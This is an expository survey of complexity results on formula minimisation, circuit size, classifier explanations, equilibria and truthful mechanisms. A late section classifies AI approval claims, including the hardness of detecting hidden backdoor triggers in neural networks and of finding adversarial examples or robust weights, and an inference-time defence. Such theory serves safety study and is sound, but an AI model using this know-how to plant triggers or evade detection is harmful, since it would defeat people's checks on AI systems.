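The candidate "a" agrees with the original formula in all four rows, so the original is not minimal. The candidate "b" fails in the two middle rows. No formula smaller than "a" works, because a formula of size 0 is a constant and the original is not constant. Rewriting the original as a ∧ (b ∨ ¬b) also shows that it is equivalent to "a", without the table, because b ∨ ¬b is always true.

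With a hundred variables, the truth table is far too long to check, and there may be no short chain of rewriting steps that proves two formulas equivalent. A formula is valid exactly when it is equivalent to the constant "true", so testing equivalence is at least as hard as testing validity. The difficulty depends on the notation, as Buchfuhrer (2008) points out in *The complexity of formula minimization*. Equivalence can be decided in polynomial time for ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test the variables in a fixed order, so a smaller equivalent diagram is by itself a witness that a claim of minimality is false.

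### From short terms to short formulas

The formula in the table is in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which means it joins terms with "or", and each term joins variables or negated variables with "and". In 1998 Christopher Umans proved that minimising DNF formulas is Σ₂-complete. His proof links the size of the smallest DNF formula to how far a single term can shrink while still guaranteeing that a formula is true. In the example, the term a ∧ b guarantees the formula, but so does "a" alone. For a longer term, one can ask whether some k of its parts still guarantee the formula. This is already an ∃∀ question, because there must be a selection of k parts such that every assignment satisfying them also satisfies the formula.

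Finding even a nearly smallest formula can be hard. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ₂ᵖ minimization problems*, proved that several variants of DNF minimisation remain Σ₂-hard even if the answer may exceed the minimum by a factor of nearly n^(1/3) or n^(1/2), depending on the variant. When n is a million, n^(1/3) is 100 and n^(1/2) is 1,000.

Hardness took longer to prove for formulas of unrestricted shape. The proof must show that when the original problem has the answer no, no small formula of any shape computes the function, and such lower bounds are hard to establish. Buchfuhrer and Umans proved hardness in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008), but with a weaker kind of reduction. The reductions described so far are *many-one* reductions, which translate one input into one input with the same answer. Buchfuhrer and Umans used a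 *Turing* reduction, which can query an oracle several times and combine the answers. They needed this because the threshold k in their final question depended on the smallest size of another formula. They had no expression for that size, so they found it by binary search with the oracle.

In October 2026 Jaakkola published a many-one reduction in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*, settling a question that had been open since at least 1979. An AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1, found the proof. Like the earlier reduction, this one starts from a covering problem that Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given n simple rules such that every assignment makes at least one of them true, the problem is to decide whether some k of the rules also have this property.

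Jaakkola gives each rule a switch, p₁ to pₙ, adds two more variables q and r, and forms

φ = δ ∨ (r ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬pₙ)).

Here δ is true when at least one switch is off and some true rule has its switch on. The last part of φ lists all n switches to express "some switch is off". The proof shows that k switches are enough exactly when k rules cover every case.

1. Suppose k rules cover every case. The last part matters only when δ is false. If δ is false and some switch is off, every true rule must have its switch off. One of the k rules is true, so one of their k switches is off. The formula can therefore list only those k switches.
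2. Suppose instead that the last part lists only k switches, and their rules do not cover every case. Take a case in which all k rules are false. Turn their switches on and all the others off, and set q and r to "true". Some switch is off, so φ is true. Now turn the remaining switches on. The shortened part does not mention them and stays true, but φ becomes false. The shorter formula was therefore not equivalent to φ.

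A formula with a quite different shape might still be smaller. To rule this out, Jaakkola replaces some variables with conjunctions of many copies, so that each occurrence adds a lot to the formula's size. A single occurrence of q or r takes up more than a third of the size limit. An equivalent formula within the limit can therefore contain each only once, which forces it into a shape the argument covers. The construction also lets Jaakkola write down the threshold directly, without an oracle.

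The type of reduction affects what we can conclude about witnesses. If every yes-answer to the minimisation problem had a short witness, the 2008 result would imply that a polynomial-time procedure with an NP oracle could solve every Σ₂ problem. The 2026 result would imply the stronger conclusion that NP equals coNP, as in the theorem about false ∀∃ claims.

Meyer and Stockmeyer originally asked whether the given formula is itself minimal, with no threshold k. Buchfuhrer noted that nobody had proved this version Π₂-complete, even for DNF formulas. The reductions above don't settle it, because the k they use can be well below the size of φ.

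These results concern the worst case. Buchfuhrer mentions that heuristics routinely minimise fairly large circuits in chip design. Many of these heuristics use validity tests, but Σ₂-hardness implies that no polynomial-time method using such tests can always find the smallest formula unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Circuits and truth tables

A circuit can use the output of one gate in several places, whereas a formula has to repeat that part each time. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* reports that the problem of finding the smallest circuit equivalent to a given one is in Σ₂ and is NP-hard, but that "almost nothing else is known" about its complexity, and it was unknown whether the problem is Σ₂-complete. Jaakkola's proof covers only formulas. It follows the path from the single mention of r to the end of the formula, and a circuit may have many such paths.

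The *Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (MCSP) is almost the same problem, except that the input is the function's whole truth table and a number s. The task is to decide whether a circuit of size at most s computes the function. A checker can now run a proposed circuit on every row, since the number of rows is no greater than the length of the input. The circuit is therefore a witness, and the problem is in NP. The claim that no such circuit exists becomes a coNP claim, which a critic can refute by presenting a circuit that works.

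The table for a function of 20 variables has 1,048,576 rows, and a computer can quickly test a candidate on all of them. The same function may also have a formula of a hundred symbols. Testing every row takes just as long when the input is the formula, but the time is then exponential in the length of the input. MCSP is therefore at a lower level because its input is longer, which does not make a chip designer's task any easier.

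DNF formulas show the effect of encoding most clearly, because both versions of the minimisation problem have exact classifications. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simpler proof of Masek's theorem that minimising a DNF formula from a truth table is NP-complete.

| Input | Task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formula | smallest DNF formula | Σ₂-complete |
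| truth table | smallest DNF formula | NP-complete |
| formula | smallest formula | Σ₂-complete |
| circuit | smallest circuit | in Σ₂, NP-hard |
| truth table | smallest circuit | in NP |

No one has proved unconditionally that MCSP is NP-complete. Kabanets and Cai argued in *Circuit minimization problem* (2000) that MCSP is unlikely to be in P, but that proving it NP-complete would yield strong lower bounds on circuit size that seem beyond current techniques. In 2025 Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Ilango showed that MCSP is NP-hard under what they call well-studied assumptions. For the version with formulas in place of circuits, wiki_research's *Minimum formula size problem (MFSP)* cites a result by Ilango that the problem is not in P if the exponential time hypothesis holds, but that result has now lost its support.

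The complexity of MCSP could also depend on how one measures size. One can count a circuit's gates or its wires, for instance, or allow different kinds of gates. *The New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* notes that no reductions are known between these variants, though their complexity seems unlikely to differ much.

### The shortest explanation of a model

Jaakkola came to formula minimisation from research on explaining the decisions of classifiers. A *global* explanation describes a classifier's behaviour on all inputs. If the classifier is a formula, a completely faithful global explanation amounts to an equivalent formula. It can be improved only by making it easier to understand, and size is one measure of that. If size is the measure used, finding the best global explanation is the minimisation problem above.

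A *local* explanation concerns one decision. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a job and sufficient income. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is a *sufficient reason*, meaning that if that feature stays fixed, the model approves whatever the other features are. Job and income together are another sufficient reason. The model's approval is no longer guaranteed if either is dropped from the pair, but the pair is not the smallest sufficient reason.

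The claim that a decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features has the form "there is a set of at most k features such that, for every setting of the others, the decision stays the same". This closely resembles Umans's question about shortening a term. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that deciding such claims is Σ₂-complete for neural networks with several layers. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees, where a checker can verify a proposed set by going through the leaves that remain reachable when its features are fixed. It is in P for a single artificial neuron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. An algorithm can fix the features one at a time, starting with those whose change could move the sum furthest towards the other decision, until no setting of the rest can reverse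 the decision.

A company that calls an explanation of its network's decision the shortest possible is therefore making a claim that may be false without any short refutation. If a critic proposes a shorter explanation, both sides must still establish that it is sufficient, which is a claim about every setting of the remaining features, much like a claim that the network is robust. Several weaker claims are easier to check:

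- *The explanation is sufficient.* One input with the stated features and a different decision refutes this.
- *No feature in the explanation can be dropped.* The company can supply one input per feature, on which the decision changes although all the other stated features stay the same. For an explanation with twelve features, a checker runs the model twelve times.
- *Every sufficient reason has at least four features.* Four inputs can sometimes prove this. Suppose each reverses the decision, and no feature changes in more than one of them. A sufficient reason must contain a feature from each of the four groups of changes, since otherwise it would permit one of the reversals.

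Disjoint groups of this kind do not always give the best possible bound. Suppose a model approves applicants who have at least two of three features, and an applicant has all three. Reversing the decision requires changing two features. Any two pairs overlap, so the method proves only that a sufficient reason needs at least one feature, although the smallest has two. Listing all three pairs proves that two are needed, because no single feature belongs to every pair. For larger models, the list may have to be very long, and checking that no set of k features includes at least one from every group can be hard.

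Another option is to restrict the inputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines a partial version of MCSP, in which the input is a list of examples with their correct outputs and the task is to find a small circuit that agrees with all of them. If a company claims only that its explanation is the smallest that matches its model on 10,000 listed cases, a critic can refute the claim with a smaller explanation, which a checker can test on those cases. Either explanation may be wrong on all other cases.

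Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. For a single input, a proposed circuit is a witness to the claim that a sufficiently small one exists, because a checker can run it and compare its output with the whole network's. The claim that a sufficiently small circuit works for all inputs has the form ∃∀. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of this search are intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit that works on a single input. Many remain intractable when approximate answers are allowed.

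They also identified a weaker but achievable goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Suppose we remove neurons from the network one at a time in a fixed order until none are left. The whole network produces the behaviour and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron turns a working circuit into a failing one. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. On a single input, each test is one run of the remaining circuit. The result guarantees only that this one neuron is needed, and the circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary ones.

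## Claims that an equilibrium holds or a mechanism is truthful

A claim of minimality rules out every smaller formula. A claim that an arrangement between several people is stable rules out every way in which one of them could do better by acting differently. Game theorists call a list of strategies, one for each player, a *profile*. A profile s is a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ that i could use,

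uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s with s′ as player i's strategy),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, or the expected payoff if some players choose at random. Only alternatives without randomness need checking, because the payoff of a random alternative is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them.

Suppose two people bid for a painting in sealed envelopes, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. One bidder values the painting at 10 and bids 10, and the other bids 6. The first bidder wins but gains nothing, whereas a bid of 7 would have won with a gain of 3. The bid of 7 is therefore a witness that the two bids are not an equilibrium.

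A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome. It is *truthful* (also "strategy-proof" or "incentive-compatible") if, for every participant, every true value, every false report and every combination of reports by the others, telling the truth is at least as good as lying. These quantifiers are all universal, so one profitable lie refutes the claim. The first-price auction is not truthful, because the bid of 7 is a profitable lie.

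In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses a view of truthful auctions that explains why lying never helps here. Each bidder in effect receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price that depends only on the other bids. If the only other bid for a painting is 6, any bid above 6 buys it for 6 and any bid below 6 buys nothing. A bidder who values the painting at 10 wants to buy at that price, and a bidder who values it at 5 does not. In both cases a truthful bid gets the bidder the better result, and the bidder cannot change the price by bidding differently.

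### When a program computes the payoffs

A checker with a table of all payoffs can test every inequality. But a table for n players with two strategies each has n·2ⁿ entries, which is more than 32 billion for 30 players. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, studied *circuit games*, a kind of succinct game in which a Boolean circuit computes the payoffs. In such a game, a player whose strategy is a 100-bit string has about 10³⁰ possible deviations.

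For two players, checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium of a circuit game is coNP-complete. The hardness proof needs only one player, who can either take a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit C and receive C's output as the payoff. Taking the 0 is an equilibrium exactly when no input makes C output 1. Similarly, Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found that a checker can decide whether a mechanism is truthful in polynomial time from a payoff table, but that the problem is coNP-complete when circuits describe the mechanism and people's preferences.

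When many players choose at random, even a profitable deviation may not be a witness that can be checked quickly. Suppose 100 players each toss a fair coin, and one more player chooses between a sure payoff of ½ and a gamble that pays 1 if a circuit accepts the 100 results and 0 otherwise. The last player has only one deviation to consider, but evaluating it requires determining whether the circuit accepts at least half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible results. Schoenebeck and Vadhan used this construction to show that checking an equilibrium is complete for P^#P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve with an oracle that counts witnesses. If a checker only has to distinguish an equilibrium from a profile in which someone could gain more than, say, 0.01, it can estimate the payoffs by sampling. The problem is then in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve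 in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

Tolerating small gains does not make the two-player case easier, because the difficulty comes from the number of deviations. The problem stays coNP-complete for any tolerance below the full range of payoffs.

### "This game has no pure equilibrium"

In a *pure* equilibrium, nobody chooses at random. Some games, such as matching pennies, have none. One player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to turn their coin over. The claim that a game has no pure equilibrium has the form "for every pure profile there is a profitable deviation". A critic can name a profile as a counterexample, but must then show that no deviation from it is profitable.

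Schoenebeck and Vadhan proved that deciding whether a circuit game has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂-complete, even for two players with opposite interests. In a hospital version of their reduction, the manager names a single rota or passes, and an opponent names ten absent nurses or passes. The table gives the manager's payoff, and the opponent receives 1 minus that amount.

| | Opponent names ten nurses | Opponent passes |
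|---|---|---|
| Manager names a rota | 1 if the rota still works, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Manager passes | 1 | 0 |

If some rota works despite any ten absences, the manager can name it and receive 1 whatever the opponent does. The opponent cannot improve on 0, so this is an equilibrium. If there is no such rota, whichever player has 0 can switch and get 1. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some rota works for every set of ten absences, which is an ∃∀ statement.

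John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, but finding one can be hard. The two lawyers who argue before a judge in an S₂ problem are playing a circuit game, with their arguments as strategies and the ruling as the payoff. Schoenebeck and Vadhan showed that a method for finding even approximate equilibria in circuit games could be used to decide every S₂ problem. It is harder still to decide whether a circuit game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff, a problem that is Σ₂-complete if approximate answers are allowed.

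The next table summarises their classification. The class coMA is the version of coNP in which the checker may use random sampling.

| How the game is described | Checking an equilibrium, with tiny or no error | Checking, with a fixed error | Existence of a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| payoff table, two players | P | P | P |
| small tables, each player affected by a few others | P | P | NP-complete |
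| circuit, two strategies per player | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete | NP-complete |
| circuit, two players | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| circuit, no restrictions | coNP^#P-complete | coMA-complete | Σ₂-complete |

In the rows with NP-complete existence problems, a pure equilibrium is its own witness, because each player has few alternatives and a checker can try them all.

### Deviations by groups

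A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) gives an example with five friends who each choose between the cinema and the opera. In one equilibrium, Frank and Pauline are at the opera, Robert and Mary are at the cinema, and everyone has a payoff of 1. Nobody gains by switching alone, since each cares about who else is there, but if Frank, Pauline, Robert and Mary all switch, each of them gets 2.

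In a *strong* equilibrium, no group can change its choices so that every member gains. Gottlob and colleagues proved that checking whether a pure profile is strong is coNP-complete, even if each player has a handful of actions and is affected by at most three others. Checking an ordinary equilibrium in such games is easy, but n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. If a profile isn't strong, a group and its new choices are still a witness.

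Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is Σ₂-complete for the same games, while deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Requiring stability against groups therefore raises the complexity of both checking an equilibrium and deciding whether one exists by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Deviations followed by more play

In a game with several moves, the value of a deviation may depend on what others do next. Suppose a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens nearby. If the rival stays away, it earns 0 and the shop earns 5. If the rival opens, each loses 1 in a price war or earns 2 by sharing the market.

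"The rival stays away, and the shop would fight" is a Nash equilibrium. The rival would get −1 if it opened and the shop fought, and the shop loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if the rival did open, the shop's optimal response would be to share, which would give the rival 2. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium excludes such empty threats because it must be an equilibrium from every position, including those the players never reach.

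In longer games, optimal later play can itself be hard to compute. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* (2018) considers workers who accept or reject job offers in turn. Writing out a complete subgame-perfect equilibrium takes exponential space. Deciding whether the first worker accepts is PSPACE-complete even if nobody's preference list has more than three entries, though it is in P if the lists on one side have at most two. A critic who says that the first worker should have waited must therefore defend a claim about everyone's later decisions.

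The situation changes when the full strategy profile is part of the input. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, studied games with chance events in which small machines play the strategies. The number of rounds is written in binary, so a short description can specify an exponentially long game. Checking that a profile is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, but checking that it is subgame-perfect, which is a stronger property, is in PSPACE and therefore easier unless the two classes are equal.

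Checking subgame perfection and checking Nash equilibrium involve different deviations. For subgame perfection, it is enough to test at each position whether a player gains by changing one action and then returning to the profile. The profile fixes everything that follows, so a checker can evaluate each change separately. A profile can fail this test at a position that play never reaches and still be a Nash equilibrium, which is the weaker property. To check for a Nash equilibrium, a checker must find the best complete plan for a deviating player, and the obvious way is to work backwards from the last round.

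### Mechanisms designed for checking

Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, asked why participants should believe that a mechanism is truthful, and proposed restricting mechanisms to a form that makes this easy to verify. In their example, n people report where they live along a road, and a mechanism places a facility, such as a library, that everyone wants as close to their own home as possible.

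Placing a library at the average of the reported locations is not truthful. If people live at 0, 0 and 9, honest reports put the library at 3, but the third person can bring it to 9 by reporting 27. Placing it at the median is truthful, because a person can move the median only by reporting a location on the other side of it from their home, which moves the library further away from them. The median also minimises the total distance between people's homes and the library.

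Brânzei and Procaccia studied mechanisms written as decision trees. Each branching point compares two reported locations, and each leaf gives the library's position as a weighted average of the reports. For every person and every pair of leaves, their algorithm looks for true locations that lead to the first leaf and a lie by that person that leads to the second and brings the library closer to them. These conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find a solution, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. If there is no solution for any person and pair of leaves, the mechanism is truthful.

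The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, but a tree that computes the median is exponentially large. In the worst case, the total distance under a truthful tree of polynomial size exceeds the minimum by a factor of order n/log n, which is about 50,000 for a million people, ignoring constants. Such a tree reaches some leaf after only about log n comparisons, so it may place the library without looking at where most people live.

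This limitation comes from the chosen format. The median has the short proof of truthfulness given above, which works for any number of people, but the algorithm takes trees as input, not proofs. Randomness removes most of the limitation. Building the library next to a randomly chosen person is truthful whoever is chosen, and its expected total distance is less than twice the minimum. More elaborate random trees of polynomial size come within any fixed percentage of the minimum.

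### "No truthful mechanism does better"

If the aim is instead to keep the library close to whoever lives furthest from it, the midpoint between the two outermost people is best, but choosing it is not truthful. Brânzei and Procaccia cite a proof that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee less than twice the best possible distance. This claim has the form "for every mechanism there is a flaw". To refute it, a critic would have to propose a deterministic mechanism and show that it is truthful and always stays below that bound.

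Here a short argument gives a flaw in every proposed mechanism. Suppose a mechanism always does better than twice the optimum. If two people report 0 and 1, the smallest possible maximum distance is ½, so the mechanism must put the library at some point y strictly between them. Suppose the second person actually lives at y. If both tell the truth, the smallest possible maximum distance is y/2, so the library must go strictly between 0 and y. By reporting 1 instead, the second person brings it exactly to y. Running any proposed mechanism on these two pairs of reports therefore produces either a profitable lie or a case in which the mechanism fails to do better than twice the optimum.

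Golowich and Li found another claim about all mechanisms that is easier to settle than its form suggests. A mechanism is *obviously* strategy-proof if, whenever someone has to act, the worst possible result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. Ascending auctions have this property, but sealed second-price auctions do not. The claim "some obviously strategy-proof mechanism implements this rule" ranges over an enormous number of sequences of questions. But a question that is safe in this sense stays safe after other answers narrow the possibilities, so asking it early does no harm. If no suitable mechanism exists, the questioning must get stuck at some set of possible preferences, and this set provides a witness that none exists. When circuits describe the rule and the preferences, the problem is therefore coNP-complete rather than Σ₂-complete.

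For other goals, a bound has to replace a proof of optimality. When bidders' values are correlated, even approximating the highest revenue that a truthful deterministic auction can earn is NP-hard. Guo and colleagues bound this revenue from above by calculating the revenue of a simple rule that is usually not truthful but earns at least as much as any truthful auction. They then train a small neural network to imitate the rule and use an exact solver to check that a winner who raises their bid still wins. An auction with this property is truthful if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. When the check fails, the solver returns bids that show the violation, which can guide further training.

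In the main comparison, the resulting auctions earned on average 0.26% less than the bound, while those from the best alternative method earned 2.7% less. Even the best truthful auction could at most close that 0.26% gap. The exact check works only for very small networks.

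## Which level AI approval questions occupy

A user may accept a single answer from an AI system, an engineer may accept a program it wrote, and a regulator may admit the whole system to the market. These approvals depend on claims with different quantifiers. Suppose for now that the approver has a test R that decides in polynomial time whether a response y is adequate in a situation x. The table classifies ten such claims by complexity. Inputs, replies and plans have polynomial length unless the claim removes that limit.

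| Claim to approve | Quantifiers | Class | What shows that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer passes the test | none | P | running the test |
| This code is right on all inputs | ∀ input | coNP-complete | one input |
| No better plan exists | ∀ plan | coNP-complete | one better plan |
| Every request has a reply that is both safe and useful | ∀ request ∃ reply | Π₂-complete | a request, and a proof that every reply fails |
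| The model has no hidden trigger | ∀ trigger ∃ input | Π₂-complete | a trigger, and a proof that it works on every input |
| Some setting of the weights is safe on all inputs | ∃ weights ∀ input | Σ₂-complete | a proof that every setting has an unsafe input |
| The system can stay safe for T turns against an adaptive adversary | ∀∃ repeated T times | PSPACE-complete | a counter-strategy for the adversary |
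| One agent with partial information can earn K on average | ∃ policy | PSPACE-complete | a proof that every policy earns less |
| Several agents who see different things can earn K on average | ∃ joint policy | NEXP-complete | a proof that every joint policy earns less |
| This program never does harm, however long it runs | ∀ input ∀ time | undecidable | one harmful run, of any length |

The claim about code is in coNP if the code runs quickly and the test can recognise a wrong result. It is coNP-complete because any logical formula can become a program that reads an assignment and gives a wrong result exactly when that assignment makes the formula false. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses a similar argument for the claim that a given policy is perfectly safe. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a neural network's output always stays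 at or above ½, even if the network reads only one number between 0 and 1 and has at most four neurons per layer.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and every other plan is an assignment of truth values to the variables of a given formula, worth 1 if it satisfies the formula and −1 if it does not. Then doing nothing is the best plan exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Any claim of the form ∀x∃y R(x, y) can be restated as the claim that every request has a reply that is both safe and useful. Let x be the request and y the reply, count every reply as safe, and count a reply as useful if R(x, y) holds. Requiring both properties adds no quantifier, since the test can check both at once. But a company that shows that every request has a safe reply and that every request has a useful reply has not shown that every request has a reply that is both.

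A hidden trigger is a small patch of pixels that makes a network put every image carrying it into one category. Wurm proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) that deciding whether such a trigger exists is Σ₂-complete if each pixel in the patch can take only finitely many values. A tool that certifies networks against small changes to a single input answers coNP questions. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no procedure can always detect triggers with polynomially many calls to such a tool. Some detection methods address a different problem, in which the pixels can take any real value. In Wurm's construction, a pixel halfway between "true" and "false" satisfies neither, and in one example this makes a clean network appear to have a trigger.

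For the T-turn claim, suppose the adversary's requests set the ∀ variables of a quantified formula, the system's replies set the ∃ variables, and the conversation counts as safe when these values satisfy the formula. The system can then stay safe exactly when the quantified formula is true. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete when T is part of the input. For a fixed T, it belongs to Π₂ₜ.

### Attacking a classifier and training a robust one

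The row about weights comes from research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier puts into a different class. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares how hard it is to find them with how hard it is to train a network that has none. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An attack on an input succeeds if some other input within distance ε gets a different class. That other input is a witness, so deciding whether an attack can succeed is in NP.

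Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete by turning a formula with n variables into a classifier that reads n numbers. The attack starts from the point where every number is ½ and may change each by up to ½. The classifier outputs 0 at the starting point. Everywhere else, it treats numbers above ½ as "true" and the rest as "false", and outputs 1 if the formula holds and 0 otherwise. An attack therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

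The hardness proof for training divides the formula's variables into two groups, x and y. The network's adjustable weights store x, and the attacker controls y. Robust weights exist exactly when there is an x such that for every y the formula is false. Finding robust weights is therefore Σ₂-hard, even if the network only has to be robust around a single input.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. The theorem supports this only indirectly, because it concerns the worst case and attackers have other advantages. They can study the finished network and concentrate on one weak input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

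The weights in this proof are 0s and 1s, and real-valued weights can change the complexity class. Wurm asked whether a chip that stores each weight with a small error could make a network unsafe for some combination of errors and input. Even for networks without nonlinear neurons, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, because the network's output contains products of unknown weights. The claim that the chip is safe contains only "for every", but a flaw in it may have no short witness, since the errors that cause the failure may have too many digits to write down. If the chip stores each weight with a fixed number of digits, a flaw has a short witness again.

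Marro and Lombardi also proposed a defence, Counter-Attack, that runs at inference time. It attacks each input the network receives, and if it finds a differently classified input within ε, the system gives no answer and can pass the input it received to a slower but more reliable judge, such as a person. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by less than ε so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Counter-Attack searches around the altered picture, finds an input that the network classifies differently, such as the original, and flags the altered picture. If the search is exact, no attack within ε can succeed.

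An attacker who is willing to make larger changes must find a picture such that the network assigns the same wrong class to every picture within ε of it. Deciding whether such a picture exists is an ∃∀ question, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂-complete.

| Defence | Defender's task | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Σ₂-hard, once | NP-hard |
| Counter-Attack | NP-hard, for every input | Σ₂-hard |

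This reversal requires the defender to solve a hard problem for each input, and Counter-Attack may flag a large share of inputs if the network is not very robust. Marro and Lombardi also expect attacks to be easy in practice if the attacker can make changes much larger than ε.

Because exact search is slow, an experiment tested whether faster heuristic attacks could replace it. The experiment used 18 small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits or small photographs. For over 2,200 images of each type, it compared the nearest adversarial example found by any of seven heuristics with the nearest one found by an exact solver. The heuristics overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by an average of 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for photographs. These errors were predictable, since a straight-line fit to the heuristic distances explained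 more than 99% of the variation in the true ones. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, but a faster version of the heuristics was about as accurate and ran in eight hours on one ordinary machine.

These averages exclude the images for which the solver could not establish the exact minimum, about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs. The test images also were not chosen to mislead the heuristics, as an attacker's images would be. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at that input, but one may still exist when a heuristic finds none.

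### Plans that an opponent can disrupt

The claim that no better plan exists gets harder to check when a plan's value depends on an opponent. Suppose someone can delete 50 accounts from a social network and wants no group of 300 mutual friends to remain. The question is whether there are 50 accounts such that every group of 300 mutual friends includes at least one of them. This problem is Σ₂-complete in general.

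*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (Grüne and Wulf, 2023) shows that many problems in robust and bilevel optimization follow this pattern. In bilevel optimization one party decides first and another responds, and in robust optimization uncertain circumstances take the place of the second party. Grüne and Wulf used reductions that preserve the answer and also match the elements of one problem's solutions with elements of the other's, so that blocking an element has the same effect in both. They obtained more than 70 complete problems this way, based on 25 classical NP-complete ones such as finding a short tour or packing a knapsack. Blocking every solution at the lowest cost is Σ₂-complete. Two-stage problems, in which a planner commits to part of a plan, learns what has gone wrong and then completes it, are Σ₃-complete. The hospital board's question about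 fifty temporary nurses has the same form.

*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which a defender and an attacker take turns protecting and blocking elements. These games are Σₖ-complete with k stages and PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input.

The level affects which software can help. Integer programming, which describes a problem with linear constraints on whole numbers, has been very successful with NP-complete problems, but no integer program of polynomial size can express a Σ₂-complete problem unless NP equals Σ₂. Kurz and Napel posed a very small voting problem as a challenge, and Grüne and Wulf mention that it was still unsolved when they wrote.

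The extra quantifier matters less if the problem without an opponent is easy. Suppose a saboteur wants to close ten roads so that a journey takes more than an hour. Whether this is possible is an ∃∀ question, but a checker can confirm a proposed set of closures by computing the new fastest route, so the problem is in NP.

### Planning with partial information

In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly sees the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and moves to a random next state. Tables list the probabilities and rewards. If there are fewer steps than states, working backwards from the last step finds the best policy in polynomial time.

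An agent that sees only a partial signal of the state may have to consider the whole history of signals, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Deciding whether some policy has an expected reward of at least K is then PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because the tree walk for quantified formulas also works here, with the maximum taken over actions and the average over signals.

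This walk fails if two agents see different signals. The first agent must act the same way after a given history of its own signals, whatever the second has seen, so a procedure cannot choose the best action separately on each branch. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Here the evidence is a joint policy, which lists an action for every history of each agent.

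The proof resembles the questioning of two suspects in separate rooms. The agents must act as if they knew how to tile a huge square floor under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, who must name the type of tile there. It penalises the agents if they name different tiles for the same position or incompatible tiles for neighbouring ones. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding penalties only if both answer from the same correct tiling. If the floor is 2¹⁰⁰ tiles wide, 400 random bits specify the two positions, but the tiling has 2²⁰⁰ tiles.

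Since NEXP provably contains problems outside P, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the rise from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief about the state, and says that making all observations public reverses the rise. Merely allowing communication may not be enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied restricted kinds of multi-agent planning with complexity between P and NEXP, and found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any of them.

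### Programs without a time limit

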